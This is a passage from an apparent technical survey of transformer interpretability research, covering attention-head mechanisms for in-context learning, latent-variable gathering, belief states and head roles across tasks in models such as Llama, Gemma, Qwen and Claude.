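A function vector shows that a few heads carry the task, but not how they infer it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose an answer for one simple kind of rule. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, short sequences of random tokens. In ABA sequences the third token repeats the first, and in ABB sequences it repeats the second. Given two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, the model produced the right final token 95% of the time. Random tokens have no useful associations with each other, so the model has to use the pattern of repetition.

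The proposed mechanism has three stages:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last token of each example. They attend to the earlier copy of that token and write its place in the example, so that the token now carries a variable, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each example, collect the variable there, and write it as a prediction of the next variable.
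- Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the token that has the predicted variable in the unfinished example, and copy it.

The causal tests used pairs of prompts like these, with ordinary words here instead of random tokens.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ABA) | dog, car, dog | sun, cup, sun | ink, hat | ink |
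| 2 (ABB) | car, dog, dog | cup, sun, sun | hat, ink | ink |
| 3 (ABA) | dog, car, dog | sun, cup, sun | hat, ink | hat |

To test the first two stages, the researchers patched activations from prompt 2 into prompt 1. The right answer to both prompts is "ink", so a patch that only carried over the answer from prompt 2 would not change the model's answer. If the patched activations represent variable B instead, the model should apply it to "ink, hat" and answer "hat". Patching had this effect in early layers at the last token of each example, and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt.

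For the third stage, they patched from prompt 3, which keeps the rule and swaps the last two tokens. This moved the answer towards "hat" when applied to later layers at the end of the prompt. Patching single heads showed the same three groups.

This is stronger evidence than most patching experiments give, because in the first test the expected answer is wrong for both prompts. The attention patterns also fit the account. Symbol abstraction heads attended to the first token in ABA examples and the second token in ABB examples, and this pattern was sharper in the prompt's second example than in its first.

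Removing heads of any one kind, starting with the most influential, quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing the least influential heads from the same layers had this effect only after almost all the heads in the model had been removed. The mechanism may be less abstract than its name suggests, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the token, even though they were more similar when the variable matched than when the token did.

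In this task, a variable is hard to distinguish from a position. "B" could simply mean "the second place in the example", and Yang and colleagues suggest that the first heads copy relative position. The symbolic induction heads would then resemble the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which write position information that steers the attention of the name movers. The patching experiments test each stage separately, so the evidence for the links between stages comes mainly from the order of the layers and the attention patterns. The experiments also cover only one model and 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

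Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with function-vector scores on the same task (0.82) but only weakly with ordinary induction scores (0.13). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same here. Part of the higher correlation is expected, because both scores measure how patching a head's output changes the answer to an ABA or ABB prompt. Even so, the result suggests that a function vector could contain the variable that comes next.

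Across the three stages, symbol abstraction heads gather information and retrieval heads read information gathered earlier. Symbolic induction heads do both, since they collect what the abstraction heads stored and write something that the retrieval heads use.

### When the prompt states the task

A prompt can state its task as a question instead of giving examples. In retrieval-augmented answering, a system finds a relevant document and puts it in the prompt with the question, so the model can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for using each source in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

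In one illustration, a document claims that Mike Tyson is a firefighter. In-context heads support the answer "firefighter", which comes from the document, while parametric heads support "boxer", which the model learned in training.

To find the two kinds, the researchers used AttnLRP, which traces an answer's logit back through the layers much as Tan and colleagues' method does. They compared each head's relevance $R_h$, the part of the logit assigned to it, in two situations, counting only positive amounts:

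$$D_h = \text{average } R_h(\text{false answer}) \text{ with a false document} \;-\; \text{average } R_h(\text{true answer}) \text{ with no document}$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. The researchers used only questions where the model gave the document's answer in the first situation and the true answer in the second.

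In one experiment, researchers removed heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the response. Removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and on whether the prompt included a document. Removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads made little difference. Removing heads chosen on one set of questions also lowered recall on another. Removing about 20 in-context heads had the same effect as removing 100 heads chosen by attention weights.

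The roles of parametric and in-context heads overlapped somewhat. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the prompt contained a document, and helped slightly when the document was false. But removing in-context heads clearly lowered recall even without a document, probably because some of them process the question.

Kahardipraja and colleagues divide in-context heads into task heads, which carry the instruction, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the document. In their map of Llama 3.1, the middle layers process instructions and later layers retrieve answers. Function vectors from these heads can also transfer an instruction to another prompt. In one example, patching the vector for "What is his occupation?" into a prompt about Margaret Mitchell makes the model say that she is a novelist.

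One would expect this order if the middle layers identify the task and later layers carry it out. The categories are less certain, because the method always selects 100 heads of each kind. It also leaves out negative relevance, so it can't find heads that make an answer less likely.

### Off-by-one addition

The order changes when a rule applies to a result the model must first compute. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, prompted models with false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The answer that fits the examples is 7. All six models they tested could do this, and accuracy rose with the number of examples.

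Path patching in Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, led to three groups of heads. The researchers propose that they work as follows:

1. At "=" in each example, the model has already computed the ordinary sum. At the answer that follows, previous-token heads attend back to "=" and record that the answer differs from that sum.
2. At the last "=", function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples and write "+1".
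3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers attend mostly to the current token and the start token, and help to settle the output.

The first two steps are structured like an induction circuit, but they carry over an operation instead of a token. To test the second step, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

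The heads contribute different parts of the add-one operation. The researchers added the heads' outputs to the model's computation as it processed "2=2" followed by "3=", which it would normally complete with 3. One head promoted the next number, another promoted all larger digits, and a third suppressed the original number. Together, the outputs of nine heads raised the prediction by one.

| Model | Layers | Previous-token heads that record the discrepancy | Heads that write "+1" |
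| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 29 to 38 | 25 to 39 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 21 to 24 | 23 to 26 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 27 to 30 | 29 to 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 29 | 30 and 31 |

In Llama-2, the heads that write "+1" are in the last three layers, 29 to 31 (counting from 0). The ten strongest function-vector heads that Todd and others found in the same model are in layers 9 to 16. Ye and colleagues suggest that the "+1" heads do the same kind of job as the function-vector heads but become active only when late layers perform the second step of a task.

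When the examples show off-by-one addition, such as "1+1=3", heads gather the evidence for the rule only in later layers, because the model must first compute that 1 + 1 is 2. A function vector can therefore form at very different depths, depending on how much computation must come before it.

The circuit is incomplete. On its own, it reproduces 78% of the change in logits between ordinary and off-by-one addition. One of Gemma's six "+1" heads is in layer 25, below all the previous-token heads the researchers found, so it must get its information elsewhere. The researchers also searched for the circuit using four-example prompts, on which Gemma's accuracy was only 33%.

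The same six heads mattered in other tasks that involve a shift, such as answering a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one. They also contributed to addition in base 8, where Gemma needs to adjust the ordinary sum only when a digit carries over. Gemma failed to make the right adjustment in over 80% of the sums that needed one. It could infer a shift from examples, but it couldn't reliably infer when to apply it.

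### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads that respond to the examples make the answer those examples call for less likely. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on prompts with four pairs of numbers, each pair labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. The label depended either on a comparison, such as whether the pair's sum exceeds 7, or on whether the sum is divisible by a certain number.

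Wang selected heads partly by how their direct logit attribution changed when the labels in the examples were shuffled. Patching each head's direct path to the output then showed whether it supported or opposed the right label. Over the six combinations of model and rule family, this gave 54 supporting and 27 opposing assignments, with some heads counted once for each family. Zero ablation on 500 new prompts per combination had these effects on accuracy:

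| Rules and model | Intact | Supporting heads removed | Opposing heads removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison, 410 million | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Comparison, 1 billion | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparison, 1.4 billion | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Divisibility, 410 million | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Divisibility, 1 billion | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
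| Divisibility, 1.4 billion | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in every case. The effects of the two groups can also cancel out. In the smallest model on comparison rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the opposing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both left the average unchanged, so ablating the two groups only together would have suggested that these heads have no effect.

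The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because the intact models barely solved the task. If the numbers and rules are drawn evenly, one label is right about 61% of the time under the comparison rules and 71% under the divisibility rules. A model that always gave this label would do at least as well as any intact model, so removing heads might raise accuracy just by making a model favour the more common label.

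Mean ablation, which keeps a head's constant preference for one label, gave less consistent results. Removing the opposing heads this way changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points. Removing the supporting heads raised accuracy on the divisibility rules by 4 to 9 points, even though it lowered the average log odds of the right label.

Wang also chose the heads by direct logit attribution instead of the standard function-vector procedure, which can miss heads that write a representation of the task for later layers to use. The results show that heads sensitive to the examples can oppose each other, but not how common this is among function-vector heads as Todd and others defined them.

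### Grown and looped models

The way a model gets its layers also affects which heads it relies on. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 layers from the start. The grown model started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, with each copy training independently afterwards. The looped model had 28 distinct layers but ran a block of eight of them twice, for 36 layer steps in every pass.

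The researchers repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again sparing the top 2% of the other kind of head. In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. The earlier result therefore also holds at 3 billion parameters, where the ordinary model is much newer than Pythia or GPT-2.

But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. This difference between the models was clearer when they predicted ordinary text. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with the length of the text. Losing induction heads eventually did more damage than losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but function-vector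 heads remained more important throughout in the ordinary model.

Copying layers probably explains part of this in the grown model. Its twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the twelve descend from two heads that already showed strong induction before the first duplication. Function-vector heads also spread by copying, but they emerged later in training. Six of the top twelve descend from two ancestors.

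Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so chance differences between training runs could contribute to the shift. But the lineages show that a head's depth can reflect how a model was built. In the grown model, strong induction heads recur every four layers, from the early layers well into the later ones, because duplication put copies of them there.

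## Is a hidden variable gathered in advance or when the prompt asks for it?

Every answer to a few-shot prompt depends on the rule behind the examples, but a passage of ordinary text contains many facts that no later token will need. For example, a model could work out the language of a passage and store it in case a question comes up, or it could leave the evidence where it is and move it only when a question requires it.

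Because of the causal mask, only the vectors from a question onwards can depend on that question, so whatever a model stores at the tokens of an earlier passage must be gathered without it. A model can also gather information in advance and then retrieve it when the prompt calls for it. In the toy model, gathering head E writes "French" at the comma before it is used, and reading head R later moves it to the colon. It is still unclear how much models store beyond what they use for their current prediction, and how much the information that reaches a question depends on what is being asked.

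### Computing features for future tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why the vector at one token may hold information that helps at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will help later, even though it does nothing for the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, the model computes a feature for the current prediction that also happens to help later. If "French" at the comma already improves the prediction of the next word, it is a breadcrumb.

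To separate the two, the researchers changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts what the model computes at earlier tokens, because the late token attends to them. Myopic training blocks this adjustment. Late tokens can still attend to earlier ones, but training shapes each vector only for the prediction at its own position. A model that needs pre-caching should do worse when trained this way.

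They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a second input that indicates which case applies. A two-layer model can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in layer 1, where the current output doesn't need it, and add up ten stored values in layer 2. Linear probes found these values after layer 1 in normally trained models. At $p = 0.01$, no later position uses about 90% of them ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but the model computed them anyway. Its normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

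On ordinary text, by contrast, a model with GPT-2's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions reached only 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of the information this small model used from earlier tokens was therefore breadcrumbs.

Myopic training hurt performance more in larger Pythia models, up to the largest one tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters. But those runs started from pretrained models, so part of the drop may come from having to undo features the models had already learned.

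Multiplication showed pre-caching more clearly. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. When they lengthened the padding from five digits to ten, the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, while the normally trained model's accuracy rose to 99%. The normal model presumably used the positions of the zeros for calculations it needed later.

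Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training raised the loss much more in tiny models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. This is hard to compare with the GPT-2 result because the texts and models differ, and because Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter block, which also stops errors at later tokens from adjusting the matrices that make keys and values for earlier ones. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax didn't need pre-caching. Myopic models did fail on a toy task that requires an induction-like circuit, in which a head must record the preceding token at a position where the record may not be useful yet.

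Rofin and colleagues add a third reason why a vector may hold information it doesn't need. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature that training develops for one position also appears at others. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes recovered the squares that affected the next legal move better than the squares that didn't, but both better than chance. By tracing the training signal, the researchers attributed the information about unneeded squares to pre-caching and shared parameters.

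In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the researchers removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. Features for which the ratio between these effects was unusually high or low were more often about code and other formal text. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of upcoming tokens. This suggests that one can read upcoming tokens from a vector mainly because neighbouring predictions need similar features, as the breadcrumbs explanation implies.

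The task also affects how far ahead the stored information reaches. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar stored information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths stored comparatively more about later steps.

### Belief states

Some information is worth keeping even when it makes no difference to the next prediction. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, a 1, and a random digit. The current step is a latent variable. A predictor that knows the cycle but starts partway through can only assign a probability to each step, and these probabilities are its belief state. After each token $x$, the belief state $\eta$ changes to

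$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, in state $i$, produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is due | Fixed 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
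| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference. A transformer doesn't have to store it, because later positions can attend to the earlier digits again.

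In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this kind, called hidden Markov models, and tested whether a linear regression could recover the belief state from the residual stream. For a source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. After the last layer, a plane in the 64-dimensional stream reproduced the fractal. The pattern formed gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

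Another source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. No single layer represented them well, but a regression on all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and only loosely matched differences in next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token. However, each attention head reads the stream at only one layer, so no single later head could read the full belief state from these vectors.

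Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states were present, but they didn't test how the model updates them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues report that attention heads perform a constrained version of the update. The exact formula processes tokens one at a time, using the previous result at each step, whereas a head combines all earlier positions in parallel. After adapting the equations to this restriction, the researchers could predict the attention patterns and the vectors that the heads write.

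These results come from very simple sources. Shai and colleagues used sources with at most five hidden states and three different tokens. They expect a belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

### Constraints on a Sudoku board

Sudoku has a richer latent state that researchers can still check exactly. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions in which each token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They examined its vectors at the marker that separates the clues from the first move.

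In the middle layers, linear probes identified with perfect accuracy which digits were present in each row, column and three-by-three box. Probes for the digit in a particular cell were at most 80% accurate. The marker thus represents the constraints on the next move more clearly than the contents of the board. To test whether the model uses these constraints, the researchers edited the vector to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the target cell's row, column and box. This changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases.

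Many middle-layer heads attended from the marker mainly to the clues in one box or in a group of three adjacent boxes. Their outputs lowered the logits of digits already present there and raised those of missing digits. These heads collect clues from many positions and also affect the prediction directly, so neither "gathering" nor "reading" fully describes them.

A complete record of the constraints may serve the model's very next prediction, because the model has to find a cell where a digit is forced, and any row, column or box could contain one. The record would then be a breadcrumb, even if it looks like preparation for later moves.

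### One passage, five instructions

A more direct test is to keep the text fixed and change what the prompt asks for. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) does this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers.

Mazaheri's study builds on work by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others (2026). According to Mazaheri, they found a set of directions in the residual stream whose contents a model can report, and found that a latent variable is more present there when a task requires using it flexibly. They call these directions a workspace, which could suggest that the variable is already at the position and a gate controls whether it enters the workspace. Mazaheri tested this idea against the alternative that attention has to bring the variable to that position.

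Each prompt contains a table that pairs four languages with letters, then three sentences in one of those languages, and finally one of five instructions.

| Instruction | What the model has to do | Does it need the passage's language? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Continue the passage | Yes, but it never names it |
| Report | Name the language | Yes |
| Flexible | Give the letter paired with the language | Yes, to look up the letter |
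| Control | Decide whether the passage contains a question mark | No |
| Supplied | Give the letter paired with a different language, named in the instruction | No |

The table and passage come first, so any difference between the five prompts must arise at the instruction or after it. Every prompt includes the table because the main difference between instructions grew by 26% when Mazaheri printed the language's name only where the task needed it.

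A single linear probe, trained on every instruction except "supplied", recovered the passage's language at the query position, the end of the prompt where the model answers. Its accuracy across 20 languages ranged from 57.5% under the control instruction to 80.8% under the report instruction. With shuffled labels it reached 9%. A fairer baseline may be 25%, which a probe could reach by detecting only which four languages the table lists and guessing among them. The control result is still more than twice that, so some information about the language reaches the end of the prompt even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

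To measure how readily the model could name the language, Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens. It estimates what the vector $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ would do to the logits if the later layers had their average effect:

$$\lambda = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

A higher rank for the language's name among these scores means that the language is more readable. The name's percentile rank was 0.089 higher for flexible prompts than for control prompts, although the model answered 94% of each correctly. It was 0.050 higher for flexible prompts than for supplied prompts, which need the same table lookup but not the passage's language.

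### A window around layer 39

The next experiment tested where this readable information comes from. Mazaheri took two flexible prompts, a donor and a target, with passages in different languages, and patched one component's activation at the query position from the donor into the target. Mazaheri then used the lens to measure how far the donor's language had risen in rank three to five layers higher. The scores below use the base-10 logarithm of the rank, so a rise from 100th to first place counts as 2.

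| Patched layer | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 33 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 36 | +0.44 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 39 | +1.91 | +1.62 | −0.40 |
| 42 | +1.60 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| 48 | +0.91 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The language becomes transferable in a narrow range of layers. At layer 39, patching the attention output raises the donor's language about 41-fold in rank, while patching the whole residual stream raises it about 81-fold. The attention output's effect is 85% of the stream's, though this isn't strictly a share because it compares two separate patches on a logarithmic scale. The MLP output works against the transfer.

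The location of the transfer is also approximate, because Mazaheri patched only every third layer from 12 to 48. In this model, every fourth layer has standard attention and the rest use a recurrent substitute, so the patched layers included only three with standard attention (15, 27 and 39). Layers 35 and 43, which Mazaheri did not patch, might also contribute to the transfer.

When the task needed the language, the stream's effect at layer 39 was 30.3 times the largest effect below the window, compared with 4.2 times with the control instruction. Patching the attention output at layer 39 raised the donor's language by 1.61 when the task needed it and by 0.10 with the control instruction. So a little of the language reaches the query position with either instruction, but attention brings in much more when the task requires it.

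This result depends on how one measures readability. With percentile ranks, the window wasn't clearly stronger than the layers below it. Percentiles hide differences near the top of a large vocabulary. In one control prompt, the language's name was at the 99.5th percentile but only in 1,155th place, and none of the highest-ranked tokens were related to language.

### From readable to used

Mazaheri also ran a test that needed no lens, patching the residual stream at the last twelve positions from a donor passage into a target passage. For example, the target passage might be in Japanese, with a table that pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V, while the donor passage is in Swedish and its table uses other letters. If the patch carries over the language, the model should answer V, because it would apply the target's table to the donor's language. Mazaheri subtracted the rate at which the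 model gave other wrong letters from the rate at which it gave the predicted letter.

The patch had no effect up to layer 33. It raised the rate of the predicted letter by 7 to 11 percentage points at layer 36 and by 30 to 40 points at layer 39. From layer 48, the model gave the target's correct answer only about 20% of the time. The patch was therefore replacing most of the computation, and the test could no longer isolate the language. In a separate comparison, patching only the last token raised the rate by 2.5 points, which could be chance, while patching the last twelve raised it by 34 points. This suggests the model uses information spread over several tokens of the instruction.

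The lower edge of the window doesn't show that the language is absent from earlier layers. When Mazaheri inserted the donor's language at layer 33, it had disappeared by layers 46 to 51, but about half of it survived when inserted at layer 36. Mazaheri thinks later heads most likely attend to the target's passage again and restore the original language, but the experiment didn't test this by hiding the passage after the patch.

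The language itself accounts for part of the effect on answers. Removing the direction for the donor's language from the patched vector at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted letter by 11 to 19 points, while removing an equally large component in a random direction made no difference. At least half of the effect remained after the language direction was removed, and the source of that remainder is unknown.

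The attention output at layer 39 had much less effect on answers than on the lens readout. Patching it produced the predicted letter in 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 for the residual stream. On those pairs, the stream, the attention output and one of its heads shifted the readout by similar amounts (1.63 to 1.83). But the stream raised the predicted letter's logit margin over other wrong letters by 2.56, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the other two. A large shift in the readout is therefore poor evidence that a component strongly affects the answer.

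Patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42 at once had no clear effect on answers either. One possible explanation is that the answer also depends on what lower layers wrote to the residual stream. Another is that the 14 replacements don't work together in an otherwise unchanged run.

Mazaheri describes the gather as necessary but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes mostly from interventions on the whole stream. Replacing the stream at layer 39 with its average lowered accuracy by 60 points on report and 12 on flexible, and raised it by 8 on control. Replacing only the attention output with its average lowered accuracy by just 2 points on report and flexible, which could be chance. Setting that output to zero lowered accuracy by 8 points on flexible and did not change it on report. Other layers can apparently supply the language when layer 39 doesn't,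 so its attention may be the main route but not an indispensable one.

### Other models, tasks and donor prompts

The answer test worked at a similar depth in gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 62 layers. Patching the stream at layer 37 raised the rate of the predicted letter by 11 to 17 points while the model still answered about 75% of prompts correctly. That layer's fractional depth is 0.60, within the range of 0.56 to 0.66 for the usable layers in Qwen3.6-27B. The evidence from gemma-4-31B comes from a single layer, and Mazaheri didn't repeat the lens experiment there. Llama-3.1-8B solved the unpatched task only 61% of the time, too low for the test to work.

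On a second task, Qwen3.6-27B had to track objects that changed places. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 again transferred the variable, and the MLP at that layer again opposed it. But attention's contribution was split more evenly between layers 39 and 48, and no single head dominated.

The tracking task also showed how much patching results can depend on the choice of donor prompts. Mazaheri paired targets and donors in four ways. Depending on the pairing, between 15 and 23 of the 42 tested components had a statistically significant effect, but only 14 had one in all four pairings. Nearly all the components that were significant in only some pairings were individual heads. The language experiment's evidence for a dominant head comes from just one pairing, so it is weaker than the evidence for the layer.

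We also don't know how information about the language gets from the passage to the query position. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage transferred almost nothing, perhaps because every sentence reveals the language. So we can't tell whether the heads read a summary token or many separate words. The experiments also don't completely rule out a gate. Heads in layer 39 attended more to the passage when the task needed the language. Heads in other layers did too, but the typical increase in layer 39 was about 1.9 times as large. Some earlier component may control how much attention the passage receives. All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint.

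### Relay heads and the depth of the gather

Gurnee and others had already found heads that relay reportable content from one position to another. Mazaheri reports that removing these heads selectively disrupted behaviour that depended on the transfer. Gurnee and others chose the heads by their weights and removed them at every position, so their test doesn't distinguish copying between positions from writing at a head's own position. The five instructions add a test of whether the relay changes with the task, which Gurnee and others didn't check. Their causal results are on closed models, so outside researchers can't easily repeat them.

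The window around layer 39 is past the midpoint of the network, which is late for a head that gathers context. This late position is consistent with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments, in which the last token depended on the content of earlier positions until about two thirds or three quarters of the way through. The language may be available much earlier at the passage's tokens, whose vectors no instruction can change. In that case, the heads in layer 39 read the language from the passage's tokens and gather it for the layers above.

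## Does a head keep the same role across different texts?

Most of the labels in the previous sections come from prompts designed to bring out one behaviour. GPT-2's name movers, for example, were named for what they do on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Such an experiment shows what a head does on one task, but the head may do something different on other text. A label such as "gathering head" describes the head in general only if it also fits what the head does on ordinary text.

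In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text. Their tool shows the examples on which a head attends most strongly and splits its attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They report that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what its behaviour on a narrow task suggests.

### A head with three jobs

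Earlier research found that one head in an early layer helps measure a latent variable, the width of the current line. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break and computes the width using character-counting heads in the layer below.

On ordinary text, the same head also joins the parts of words and years. The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The tokenizer also splits every year from 1000 to 1999, so that "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

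These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers looked at. To check whether the head's vectors differ between behaviours, they took the pairs of positions where the head copied most and reduced its queries, keys and outputs there to a few dimensions. All three sets of vectors formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. The examples still didn't show the exact rule for when the head attends. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

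A head can have unrelated roles without its output being ambiguous to later components, because it can write along different directions for each role. For example, it can write line widths along some directions and years along others, and a later component can read either one without the other. An MLP neuron always writes along a single direction, so its output alone doesn't show which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues say a more direct test would be to split this head into three single-purpose heads that together reproduce its output, but they haven't done this.

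The head brings earlier information to the current position in all three cases, so "gathering head" loosely describes it. But only the line width describes a wider stretch of text. Ablating the head on line breaks would measure only its line-width role, while ablating it on ordinary text would combine the effects of losing all three roles.

### Matching by sound and meaning

Induction heads can apply the same operation to more than repeated tokens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often match literal tokens, while those in middle layers match looser similarities.

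In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". At the second token of "gleam", a head attends to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, making a line break more likely as the next token. A line break has no sound, so an earlier head must have stored the sound of "dream" there, much as a previous-token head stores "Aunt" at "Sally".

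Other heads match words across languages or pair related items, such as opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" and "uncle". The usual induction score doesn't detect these matches because it counts only attention that follows an exact repeat of a token. Studies that rank heads by this score, including Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads, may therefore have left some induction heads out of the induction group.

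### One rule behind "answer selection"

The researchers also examined one of the heads described earlier that pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which this head attends most strongly are multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, unlike those of the line-width head.

In the examples that Luger and colleagues traced, the head always copies whatever is stored at the position it attends to. The model marks some content as relevant, and the head attends to that content when the model is about to produce something with a matching mark. In a multiple-choice question, the mark is "correct answer". The researchers found the same structure in a sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers, but the features were entirely different.

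One could therefore say that the head has several jobs or one general job. To decide, the researchers looked at how the head's key matrix transforms the "correct answer" feature. After this transformation, the features closest to it also mark relevant content, in contexts beyond multiple choice. These features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the head itself brings them together. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a year feature were all about years.

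Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced, because they traced only a handful of examples and "relevant content" is too vague to predict when the head should be active. If they are right, this reading head keeps the same role across tasks, and its original label was too narrow but not wrong.

### From "Ivory" to "a"

The study's clearest example of one head reading what another wrote involves a middle-layer head that responds mostly to places, people and teams. Its attention made little sense at first, because from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

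Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as "all cities in" one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. An attention map makes this look like a search for the odd one out, but the queries and keys suggest a different mechanism. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. The head mainly suppresses what belongs together, and the softmax gives the freed attention to what is left. If each of the four matching cities lost 2 points of score and the foreign city lost none, for example, the foreign city would get

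$$\frac{1}{1 + 4e^{-2}} \approx 0.65$$

of the attention that the five cities share.

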